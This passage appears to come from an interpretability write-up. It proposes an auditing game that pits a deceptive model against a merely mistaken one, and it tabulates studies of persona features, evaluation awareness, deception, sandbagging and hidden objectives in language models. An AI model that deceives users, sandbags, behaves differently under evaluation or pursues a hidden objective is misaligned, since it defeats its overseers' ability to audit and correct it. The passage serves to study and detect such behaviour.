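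A harder version of the game could plant the cause of a particular behaviour as well as the objective. Researchers could train two models to give the same false answers, one because it misunderstands the subject and the other because it has learned to mislead certain users. Auditors would then have to identify which model was which using only labelled features. If features were labelled "deception" equally often in both models, the labels would not help auditors distinguish lies from mistakes.

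### The cases side by side

The table covers the same questions for each group of features. "Both ways" means that adding and removing the features had opposite effects on the behaviour.

| Case | How the researchers picked features | Who named them | Main control | Both ways? | Rival names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic persona", GPT-4o | Rise after bad training, then steering effect | People and o3, after steering | Other shortlisted features | Yes | Jailbreaks in general unlikely; toxic language still possible |
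| "Assistant persona" and related features, GPT-4o | Fall after bad training, then steering effect | People and GPT-5 | Other shortlisted features | Often not | Earnest or neutral tone still possible |
| Persona features, Arditi and Chen | Match to change after bad training, labels and steering | Claude, with selection by hand | Model trained on good advice | Yes, with ten ablated together | General effect of fine-tuning only partly excluded |
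| Persona features, four open models | Shift after bad training, then labels | Mostly machines, with selection by hand | 50 random shifted features in each of three models | Sometimes | Subject of the training data largely excluded; villainous style still possible |
| Evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 | Rise during training, plus ad hoc searches | People, for the four main features | Ten random features | Suppression only | General disruption unlikely; noticing fraud still possible |
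| "Deception", Secret Agenda | Labels | Machines | Overall patterns of unlabelled activity | No effect on lying | Text about deception still possible |
| Sandbagging, Llama 3.3 70B | Labels | Machines | Five unrelated features and a prompt | No clear effect | Random guessing fits the results |
| Hidden objective, auditing game | Each team's own investigation | Not the object of the test | A known answer | Not the object of the test | Wrong objectives excluded by the known answer |
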